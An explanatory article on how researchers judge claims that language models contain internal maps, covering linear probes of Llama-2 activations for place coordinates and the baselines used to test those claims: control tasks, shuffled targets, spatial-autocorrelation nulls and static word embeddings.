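# Baselines for judging map-like representations in learned models

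## What does it mean to find a map inside a learned model?

A map-like representation is a pattern in the internal numbers of a learned system that corresponds to the layout of some space, such as a room or the surface of the Earth. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the numbers such a model computes while processing the city's name. In neural networks that learn to navigate, researchers find units that resemble place cells and grid cells, the neurons that help a rat keep track of where it is. Some of the same structure can be found in simpler systems, including tables of word counts, lists of which country each city belongs to, and untrained networks. Interpreting a reported map therefore requires asking how much of it a simpler system would have produced under the same test.

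Much of the recent argument concerns Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Llama-2 is old by the standards of 2026 and its scores are now only of historical interest, but the method is still in use. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probe recent open models layer by layer after training them further on descriptions of Los Angeles and London. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a more flexible tool to the smallest Llama-2 model and Gurnee and Tegmark's list of American places.

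### From a place name to a list of numbers

The study starts from a list of 39,585 places around the world, each with its coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark drew the list from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. They used page views as a rough guide to whether a language model could be expected to know of a place. The list includes cities, lakes, islands and buildings, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. It leans towards the English-speaking world, as they acknowledge, and the United Kingdom contributes more railway stations than any other country. Gurnee and Tegmark reordered the names that ended in a state or province, about a quarter of the total, so that the last word no longer revealed the location. "Dallas County, Iowa", for example, became "Iowa's Dallas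 County".

The last word matters because a language model's numbers for it can draw on the words before it. The model cuts text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists of the current token and the tokens before it, then adds the result to the current token's list, which changes the numbers but not the list's length. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input. It holds 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, the version with 7 billion adjustable weights, and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B.

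Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model one name at a time and saved the activation at the name's last token, at every layer. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so no earlier token can reflect the whole name. At the first token of "Los Angeles", for example, the activation is the same as it would be for "Los Alamos". This problem affects nearly all the names. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), which re-examines the same data, found that Pythia, another family of models in the study, splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three tokens per name.

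### Fitting the probe

None of the 4,096 numbers is labeled "latitude", so a researcher looks for latitude by fitting a probe. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe estimates latitude by multiplying each number in the activation by its own coefficient and adding up the results. A separate set of 4,096 coefficients gives the longitude. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model.

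Write the activations as a table **A**, with one row per place and one column per number, and the true coordinates as a table **Y**, with one row per place and two columns. Gurnee and Tegmark then chose the table of coefficients **W** by ridge regression:

**Ŵ** = argmin over **W** of ‖**Y** − **AW**‖² + λ‖**W**‖² = (**A**ᵀ**A** + λ**I**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ**Y**

The term ‖**Y** − **AW**‖² is the total squared gap between the true and predicted coordinates, and minimising it alone would be ordinary least squares. The term λ‖**W**‖² penalises large coefficients. With thousands of coefficients, a regression can fit chance features of the training places, and the penalty reduces this risk. The expression on the right, in which **I** is the identity matrix, gives the solution in one matrix calculation, without gradual training. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ, the size of the penalty, by leave-one-out cross-validation,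 which compares candidate values by how well a probe predicts each training place when fitted to all the others.

The penalty reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it, so the places must be split into a training set and a test set before fitting. The training set determines the coefficients, and the test set is used only for scoring, so memorising the coordinates of training places doesn't improve the probe's test score. An ordinary split is still limited, because holding out a particular French town leaves many other French places in the training set.

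### Scoring it

The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the held-out targets that the predictions explain. If y is a true value, ŷ the prediction for it and ȳ the average of the true values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Suppose three towns lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees north. Their mean latitude is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to 800. A probe that predicts 14, 30 and 46 has squared errors totaling 32, so its R² is 1 − 32/800 = 0.96. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, because its squared errors also total 800. A probe that reverses the order, predicting 50, 30 and 10, scores −3. Perfect prediction scores 1, and there is no lower limit.

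R² measures error relative to the spread of the targets, which is very large on a global scale. A score of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about a third of a standard deviation, which for longitude is many kilometres. The map in the paper's opening figure comes from the largest Llama-2 model, whose probe scored higher than 0.88. Even so, the map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, as Ernie Davis noticed in a comment quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *muddles about models*.

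Absolute distances can mislead, because an error of 500 km is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States, where cities are close together, than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore added a second measure, the proximity error. For a given place, it is the fraction of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the place's own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. Llama-2-7B's proximity error on the world places, averaged over countries, was 0.071.

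### What the probes recovered

Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the exercise on 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They also built three datasets of dates, including the death years of historical figures, and probed those in the same way. The scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which is much more expressive than a weighted sum.

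| Model | Probe | World R² | United States R² | New York City R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-7B | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-13B | nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B | nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The world result has been reproduced, so it is not a coding error, however one interprets it. Barenholtz refitted the probes on the released places with the original split and got 0.87 for Llama-2-7B, compared with the published 0.88.

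The probe's R² is 0.91 for the world but only 0.36 for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a lower score there, since the New York list consists largely of schools, churches, housing projects and similar places, most of them obscure. They also pointed out that the largest model has its best relative advantage on New York, and took this as a hint that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. All of New York fits into a few dozen kilometres, so the variance in the denominator of R² is tiny, and an error too small to notice on a world map can lower the score sharply. The low score therefore does not mean that the probe misses by more kilometres in New York than it does worldwide.

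Replacing the linear probe with the nonlinear one raises scores by 0.015 to 0.020 on the world places, barely raises them on the American places for the two larger models, and lowers the New York scores. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space linearly, meaning that position along a fixed direction in the activation tracks position on the globe. In brackets, they added the more cautious claim that a linear probe can at least decode it.

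Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a separate probe at every layer. The scores rose smoothly over roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost every point. This is consistent with the early layers assembling the name and retrieving what the model has stored about it. The Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, scored well below Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less text, about 300 billion tokens against 2 trillion for Llama-2.

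Gurnee and Tegmark also tested how fragile the result is in two ways. First, they changed the prompt given to the 70B model. Putting a question before the name, such as a request for its latitude and longitude, made little or no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them markedly, which surprised the researchers, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. Second, they tested whether a model stores the latitude of cities in one way and the latitude of lakes in another, by leaving one type of place out of the probe's training set and testing on that type. For Llama-2-7B, the proximity error on the world places rose from 0.120 to 0.151, which is worse but still far from chance, so a probe fitted on some types of place largely works on others.

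### What the authors claimed

In the published version, Gurnee and Tegmark claim that language models form detailed internal representations of where and when things are, and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". Earlier versions were worded more strongly. The abstract Marcus was replying to said the models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models", and another early version offered "preliminary evidence" for a coherent model of the process that generates the data. The current abstract refers instead to "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". Readers who argue about the paper are sometimes arguing about different versions of it.

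Gurnee and Tegmark are just as explicit that accurate probing "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". Researchers build the probe separately, after the language model is trained, and the model might produce all its outputs without using the direction that the probe found. (They also looked for individual neurons aligned with the probe and altered a few of them, which provides a different kind of evidence.) They add that representations of this sort "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". A static arrangement of places does not show what happens next, or what would happen if something changed. They say that they only conjecture, and do not show, that a fuller causal model is built on these representations.

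The strength of the claim "basic ingredients of a world model" depends on what "world model" means. Broadly, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors how some domain is arranged or behaves and that the system can use for prediction. Researchers disagree about how much of this a system has to show, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the definition "remains debatable to date". Marcus sets a high bar. He argues that correlations between where cities are and what people write about them are no substitute for a map, and that a model hardly counts as a world model if nothing downstream can use it.

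Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, propose a weaker requirement and try to make it precise. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is what the camera records, and the candidate world model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. A network contains that world model if some simple function, for instance a linear one, turns its activations into the floor-plan state, and if the floor plan is a simple function of the room. The network need not be able to simulate the results of actions. Under this definition, a successful linear probe is nearly enough to establish a world model. They see the danger in this and spend most of the paper on extra conditions that exclude trivial cases, such as when the floor plan was already present in the camera's data.

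### What a baseline is for

In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" We can't tell from the score alone. A baseline, which is a simpler system or rule given the same test, shows how much of the result can be explained without anything richer.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They take the lists of numbers that commercial models output for dated texts and draw an axis from the earliest texts to the latest. Then they check whether the other texts fall along it in date order. As a control, they pick the same number of texts at random, assign them to the "early" and "late" ends regardless of date, and repeat the procedure. If the first axis tracks time, the second should order the texts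 by date no better than chance.

A probe on place names is rarely compared with pure chance. If a simple system scored 0.85 on the world places under the same regression and split, Llama-2-7B's 0.88 would support very little about Llama-2-7B in particular. The model might still have a map, since two systems can reach the same score in different ways, but the score would no longer be evidence for one. Low scores need similar care. *Excess Separability* (2026), which applies probes to a different problem, notes that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

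The choice of baseline depends on which rival explanation is being tested. At least four are plausible for the world map, and they can all be true at once.

**The map may come from the probe.** A probe has 4,096 coefficients for each coordinate and is trained on the correct latitude and longitude of thousands of places, so the fitting could produce the layout with little contribution from the activations. The baseline here is a control task, an idea that Belinkov credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The researcher keeps the inputs, replaces the true targets with random ones and fits the probe again. Any success on random targets can only be memorisation, so the gap between the real score and the control score, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is a better guide to what the activations contain than the real score alone. A related check is to give the probe far fewer coefficients.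 Gurnee and Tegmark did this by compressing the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most.

**The training text may already contain a rough map** before any network has computed anything, if places that are close together also appear near similar words. As Marcus observes, nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. Two baselines test for this. One is co-occurrence statistics, which count how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. The other is static word embeddings, which compress such statistics into one fixed vector per word, regardless of context. The researcher substitutes these vectors for the model's activations and keeps the rest of the test the same.

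Gurnee and Tegmark knew of earlier work that recovered city locations in this way, but they set it aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. As Barenholtz points out, they did not test static embeddings on their own set of places. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, had already asked for studies of this kind to use earlier methods as baselines. Li and colleagues include the comparison in their definition by counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have read it directly off the input. They name Gurnee and Tegmark's map as a case that would take more work to establish.

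**The model stores only group membership.** Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own work. Suppose an activation contains one feature for each country, which is on when the place is in that country and off otherwise, and no information about where any country lies. Ridge regression can still build an accurate map from these features. It gives the "France" feature a coefficient equal to the average latitude of the French places in the training set, and does the same for every other country. The probe therefore puts each place at its country's average position. The result resembles a world map, but all its geometry came from the coordinates that the researcher supplied. The baseline is a group oracle, which receives only each place's true country and predicts that country's average position. Researchers can also measure within-group correlation, which shows whether a probe orders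 places correctly inside a country after the country averages are removed. They can also run a block holdout, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, which keeps whole countries out of the probe's training data.

A probe may find a map that almost any network would show, trained or not. A large network with random weights scrambles its input but does not necessarily destroy the information in it, and a probe with enough coefficients may be able to undo part of the scrambling. Belinkov cites several studies of language in which even random features carried significant information that a probe could decode. The baseline is therefore a network with the same architecture and random weights, tested with the same probe and the same data split. Its score shows how well the probe does when the network has learned nothing. This explanation also applies beyond language models. Units that resemble place cells and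 grid cells also come from networks with a particular architecture and a particular input, and a researcher who searches thousands of units for a certain shape may find some that have it by accident.

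## Could the probe have made the map itself?

Fitting a probe can produce a map that the model lacks. Suppose a model computed only two numbers per place, (1, 2) for one city and (3, 1) for another. A linear probe with coefficients of −18 and 44 would put the first city at latitude 70 and the second at −10. Other coefficients would produce any other pair of latitudes, because these two equations in two unknowns always have a solution.

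Now take 100 cities and the 4,096 numbers of a Llama-2-7B activation. The latitude probe has 100 equations to satisfy and 4,096 unknowns to do it with. Unless one city's activation happens to be an exact weighted sum of the others, the coefficients

**W** = **A**ᵀ(**AA**ᵀ)⁻¹**Y**

reproduce the targets **Y** perfectly, and they do so for every possible **Y**. If the researcher draws the coordinates at random, the training R² is still 1, and the plot is a flawless map of a planet that doesn't exist.

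The fit fails on a 101st city. The probe predicts its position as a weighted mixture of the 100 random positions, which are unrelated to its own, so the R² on held-out cities is around zero or slightly below. Therefore, only the held-out score can count as evidence. Adding training places reduces the overfitting but doesn't remove it. Gurnee and Tegmark's split leaves roughly 32,000 places for training, and ordinary least squares with 4,096 coefficients would still explain about 13% of the training variance in random coordinates.

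The simplest control is to repeat the whole procedure with the coordinates shuffled among the cities, so that Paris might get Lima's position. The held-out score should then be no better than zero. A clearly positive score suggests a mistake, such as letting the test coordinates influence some choice in the procedure.

Shuffling can also serve as a control when information is removed from a model's activations. Barenholtz removed everything that static word embeddings could linearly predict, then refitted the probe, and the score dropped sharply. To test whether removing any equally large part of the activations would have the same effect, Barenholtz also removed random directions with the same share of the variance and, separately, repeated the original removal with the embeddings shuffled among the places. Neither control changed the score much.

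### Control tasks and selectivity

A held-out test doesn't rule out memorisation when the test items repeat material from training. Such repetition is normal in studies of grammar, where the same words occur in both sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control for this situation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. One of their tasks was to label each word of a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

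For the control task, they drew one random tag for every word in the vocabulary, at roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and attached it to every occurrence of that word regardless of the sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and reproducing its arbitrary tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. They then defined

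selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large neural network are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the network also gets 92.8% of the meaningless tags right, so its success on the real ones is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the network to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve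 selectivity.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that the probe relied on it there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it was the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the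 opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. An activation that identifies the word does contain them in a sense, since the word determines the tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Labels the probe memorises add to this number, so the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy.

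Control tasks need some redesign before they are useful for maps. Each place appears only once in a list of places, so if each is assigned a random position, the probe can't learn anything in training that helps it on the test set. The control score is then about zero, and selectivity is just the original R². However, countries and words within place names do appear in both the training and test sets.

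*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build a control around a recurring feature, in this case position in the reasoning. Its probes predict which internal states will recover the right answer when copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the within-position shuffle, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

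Equivalent controls for places would be to move each country to a random location, or to shuffle coordinates among the places inside each country. A probe could do well on the moved countries just by recognising which country a place is in.

### Fewer numbers for the probe

A longer activation gives the probe more numbers to fit, which makes comparisons between representations of different sizes unfair. Static embeddings typically have 300 numbers per word, while Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096. Barenholtz therefore also compressed the activations to 300 principal components, computed from the training places only. The scores dropped only slightly, so size accounts for very little of them. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, and Pythia-2.8B's fell by 0.02 and 0.01.

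Gurnee and Tegmark compressed much more, cutting the number of coefficients by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Principal components depend only on the activations, so the coordinates don't affect which directions are kept. As they added components, R² rose slowly and the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, rose much faster. If three towns lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees north and a probe predicts 28, 30 and 32, the Spearman correlation is 1 while R² is only 0.19.

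They interpret the gap as a sign that geography is among the dozen or so strongest patterns in the activations, and that the probe needs its other coefficients to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. The result is good evidence against memorisation, because a dozen coefficients cannot store 32,000 positions. It is much weaker evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, because strong features for region or country would also appear among the top components and put places in roughly the right order.

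The choice of layer can inflate a score too. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and the best of 32 test scores is partly due to chance. This effect is probably small with thousands of test places, but it may not be with a few dozen cities. Barenholtz avoided it by setting aside a fifth of the training places and picking the layer that did best on them (layer 24), then refitting the probe on all the training places and using the test set once.

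### Maps drawn without the answers

A researcher can also avoid fitting to coordinates until the very end. Gurnee and Tegmark list multidimensional scaling among the simple techniques that earlier researchers used to recover approximate locations from language. It starts from a table of distances between every pair of items, here the distances between activations, and looks for points on a flat page whose distances match the table as closely as possible. In the classical version, with **D**² the table of squared distances and **J** the operation that subtracts the mean, the researcher computes

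**B** = −½ **J** **D**² **J**

and takes the two eigenvectors of **B** with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as the two coordinates. For ordinary straight-line distances, the result is the same as plotting the first two principal components.

Distances don't determine which way is north, so the layout can come out at any angle and may be mirrored. The researcher shifts, rotates, rescales and if necessary flips it to fit the true map, a step called Procrustes alignment. Apart from the flip, this step has four adjustable numbers (two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale), compared with 8,192 for the linear probe.

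Four is still enough to matter when there are few cities. Take two unrelated random layouts of *n* cities, each scattered in a bell-curve cloud. The best alignment explains, on average, a share of the variance equal to

(3*n* − 4) / 2(*n* − 1)²

A random layout of cities, shifted, rotated, flipped and resized to fit the real map as closely as possible, explains on average 100% of the variance in the cities' positions for two cities, 62.5% for three, 16% for ten and 1.5% for a hundred. If the researcher may also stretch and shear the layout, any three cities fit perfectly unless the layout puts them on a line. Choosing the most map-like pair among the first twelve components also makes a good fit by chance more likely, because there are 66 layouts to choose from. Researchers can control for this by fitting the alignment on some cities and scoring it on the others, or by putting random layouts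 through the same choices.

A failed alignment is hard to interpret. The first several principal components of Gurnee and Tegmark's activations separated types of entity, so multidimensional scaling would tend to separate entities by type, even though a probe can extract latitude from the same activations.

### Why an ordinary shuffle is too easy

Nearby places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Rainfall, language and house prices all vary gradually across a map, with some sharp breaks. Spatial autocorrelation makes unrelated maps correlate by accident, because two quantities that both change slowly from one side to the other often seem to rise and fall together.

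Brain researchers face the same difficulty when they compare maps of, say, gene activity and cortical thickness. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that if the values at *N* points are independent, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a variance of 1/*N*. With 10,000 points, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.3 is thirty standard deviations from zero. But if the maps are so smooth that the 10,000 points carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the same correlation is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

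An ordinary shuffle destroys the smoothness of the values, so it produces the narrow range of correlations expected from 10,000 independent points. *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder* calls the result "unrealistically unconservative". If a unit in a language model followed rainfall, its correlation with latitude would easily exceed that of every shuffled version, but the researcher could conclude only that the unit has something to do with where places are.

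A fairer null, meaning the range of scores that chance alone would produce, keeps the smoothness and breaks only the link between the two maps. One way to build it uses a variogram, a curve that shows how much the values at two points differ depending on the distance between the points. The curve climbs for a smooth map and is nearly flat for a map without autocorrelation. The software package BrainSMASH generates random maps whose variograms approximately match that of the real map. *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health* describes how the values are shuffled, smoothed, and then rescaled to restore the original autocorrelation. It used 1,000 such maps for each test.

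It also used rotation tests, also called spin tests, which move the pattern but keep it intact. The researcher projects the brain's surface onto a sphere, turns the sphere by a random angle, and gives each region the value that lands nearest to it.

Koussis and colleagues report that, for very smooth maps, both methods produce false positives 2 to 10 times as often as they should. Their alternative splits a map into patterns of different wavelengths, from coarse to fine, randomly rotates the patterns within each group of similar wavelength, and adds the patterns back together.

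These methods should transfer to the Earth, which needs no projection onto a sphere, although rotation would move many cities into the sea. A rotation test works well for comparing one unit's map with one other quantity, but poorly for a coordinate probe. Rotated latitude is still a coordinate, measured from a different pole, and a model with a real map should encode it too. A variogram-matched map is a better target. If a probe predicts arbitrary smooth surfaces as accurately as it predicts latitude, the activations hold a lot of information about which places are near each other, and latitude has no special status in them.

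De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, made autocorrelation itself the object of study. They ran about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states through Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and recorded 4,096 activation values at each of three layers. Then they treated every neuron as a map, with one value per town, and computed Moran's I:

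I = (*N* / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ) × Σ*w*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*x*ⱼ − x̄) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the neuron's value for town *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is large for neighbouring towns and small or zero for distant ones. The result is well above zero when neighbours have similar values and close to zero when the values don't depend on location. Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 (15%) had a result of at least 0.3 with p below 0.01.

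De Sabbata and colleagues used no probe, so the pattern can't have come from one, but some of it may have come from the prompts. The prompts gave the province, state or country after each name, to distinguish places such as Verona in Italy and Verona in New Jersey, and the activations were averaged over the whole prompt. Neighbouring towns therefore often shared part of their text, and a neuron that responds to the words "New York" would pass the test for a spatial pattern. The researchers expected some of this and looked for patterns that crossed the boundaries named in the prompts. The activations of several neurons changed gradually from northern to southern Italy, although no prompt mentioned north or south. This result is more interesting, but the null hypothesis was still that there was no spatial pattern at all, and word associations with province names could be enough to reject it.

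They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only some of which are active at once. Of its 32,768 features, 99.53% were zero for every place name. Of the roughly 150 that were active for any place name, 67 passed, or more than 40%.

### What a probe can pass without a map

A probe that scores well on held-out places and beats suitable controls has found information about location in the activations, but its success doesn't show how the information got there. De Sabbata and colleagues note that the Wikipedia pages for Loughborough and Market Harborough both mention "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second. Training a model to predict the next word can lead it to represent the two names similarly, whether or not it has anything resembling a map of the English Midlands. If one town is in the probe's training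 set and the other is in the test set, the probe will place the second near the first. None of these controls will rule this out, because the similarity is real and the predicted position is about right.

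## How much of the map can be recovered from word statistics alone?

Psychologists made maps from word counts fourteen years before Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together" on 50 large US cities. They used samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s, each with 3 to 5 million words.

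Many pairs of cities never share a paragraph in samples that small, so a direct count would be mostly zeros. Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, which compares words by the other words that appear around them. They built a table with one row per word and one column per paragraph (53,263 rows and 35,299 columns for the *New York Times*) and filled it with weighted counts of each word in each paragraph. They then used matrix factorisation to compress each row to 300 numbers that preserve the strongest patterns. Memphis and Nashville can have similar rows without ever appearing together if they appear with the same other words.

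The similarity of two cities is the cosine of the angle between their rows, which is 1 when the rows point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Louwerse and Zwaan used multidimensional scaling to turn the 50-by-50 table of similarities into a two-dimensional layout, then aligned it with the real map. The correlation between the layout and the map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

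Squaring those figures gives 28%, 18% and 8% of variance explained. A random layout of 50 cities explains about 3% on average after the best alignment, so the newspapers contain some information about where the cities are, but not much.

News stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlation was in the same range, at 0.32, but this test used about 250,000 times as much text. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the 50 cities on a blank page. The students' average map had a correlation of 0.56 with the real one, barely above the 0.53 from the *Wall Street Journal* text. The students did much better than the newspaper text on latitude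 and longitude taken separately.

One of their supporting results, that more text about a city makes its position more reliable, is weaker than it looks. They based it on the *Wall Street Journal*, where the correlation rose from 0.49 for the 40 least-mentioned cities to 0.66 for the five most-mentioned. But a random layout of five cities explains about a third of the variance if it may be flipped, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

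In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Nick Benesh later used the approach to recover a rough map of the fictional Middle-earth from Tolkien's text. That text is much shorter than any of the newspaper samples.

### Which way is north?

Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method, like any that works only from distances between cities, can't tell north from south. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, solved this by measuring how similar each city is to the words for the compass points. They took 25 European capitals and static word embeddings from fastText in eight languages, and defined

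linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

A capital gets a positive linguistic latitude if its vector is closer to "North" than to "South", and linguistic longitude uses "East" and "West" in the same way. No step fits coefficients to the true coordinates, so the map cannot have come from a probe.

True latitude explained 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude explained 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude. Both effects were statistically reliable, so static vectors carry a little information about absolute direction. The longitude result may also reflect politics, because "East" and "West" are political terms in Europe. Warsaw may be close to "East" because of the Cold War as well as its position.

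Gatti and colleagues also compared the text map with people's judgments. They showed 43 Italian students two Italian cities at a time and asked which was further north. The real difference in latitude better predicted whether students answered correctly, but the difference in the text map better predicted how quickly they answered. The same pattern appeared when 41 other students named the city at a dot on a map of Italy, although the text map's advantage in predicting speed was small. Some of the distortions in the text map therefore resemble distortions in people's mental maps.

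### Word2Vec against the first transformers

Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues probed static word embeddings for geography in *Distributional Vectors Encode Referential Attributes* (2015), as did Michal Konkol and colleagues in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017). Gurnee and Tegmark set both studies aside, along with others, because they covered too few cities.

That objection doesn't apply to Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), who used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They compared Word2Vec with GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) released in 2018 or 2019. They put each city into simple sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged the activations for its name over the last four layers, and fitted probes on 80% of the cities. The table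 gives the average distance between the predicted and true positions of the rest.

| Vectors | Linear probe (km) | Neural-network probe (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Control with shuffled coordinates | 6,870 to 7,070 | 7,825 to 8,057 |

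Word2Vec has the lowest error in the table when the probe is a neural network, and the second lowest, behind BERT large, when the probe is linear. GPT-2, the only transformer in the table that predicts the next word as Llama-2 does, has the highest error of the models with either probe. All the representations do far better than the shuffled controls, but their errors are still large, averaging 2,600 km or more. Predictions that accurate are roughly good enough to identify the right continent, and Liétard and colleagues called the geographic knowledge of these models "limited".

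Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the models were probably too small. The largest had 345 million weights, about 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B. This is a reasonable explanation for the transformers, since the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones. Liétard and colleagues may also have underestimated the transformers by probing only the end of each network and doing little tuning of their probes. But neither explanation applies to Word2Vec, which had only 300 numbers per word and still did as well as most of the transformers.

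### Two versions of the same comparison

Barenholtz compared static word embeddings with Gurnee and Tegmark's results in a preprint that changed substantially between its first version, in March 2026, and its second, in October. For the first version, Barenholtz fitted ridge probes to the GloVe and Word2Vec vectors of only 272 cities to predict several targets.

| Target | Result in the first version |
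|---|---|
| Latitude | recoverable, R² of 0.71 before any directions were removed |
| Longitude | recoverable |
| Mean annual temperature | recoverable, R² of 0.47 before any directions were removed |
| Elevation | near zero or negative |
| GDP per capita | near zero or negative |
| Population | near zero or negative |

The failures make the successes more convincing, because a probe flexible enough to extract any fact about a city from any 300 numbers should have extracted elevation too. Barenholtz's explanation is that a property can be recovered when it affects which words people use about a place. A hot climate changes the words in many sentences about a city, whereas a few hundred metres of altitude may change very little.

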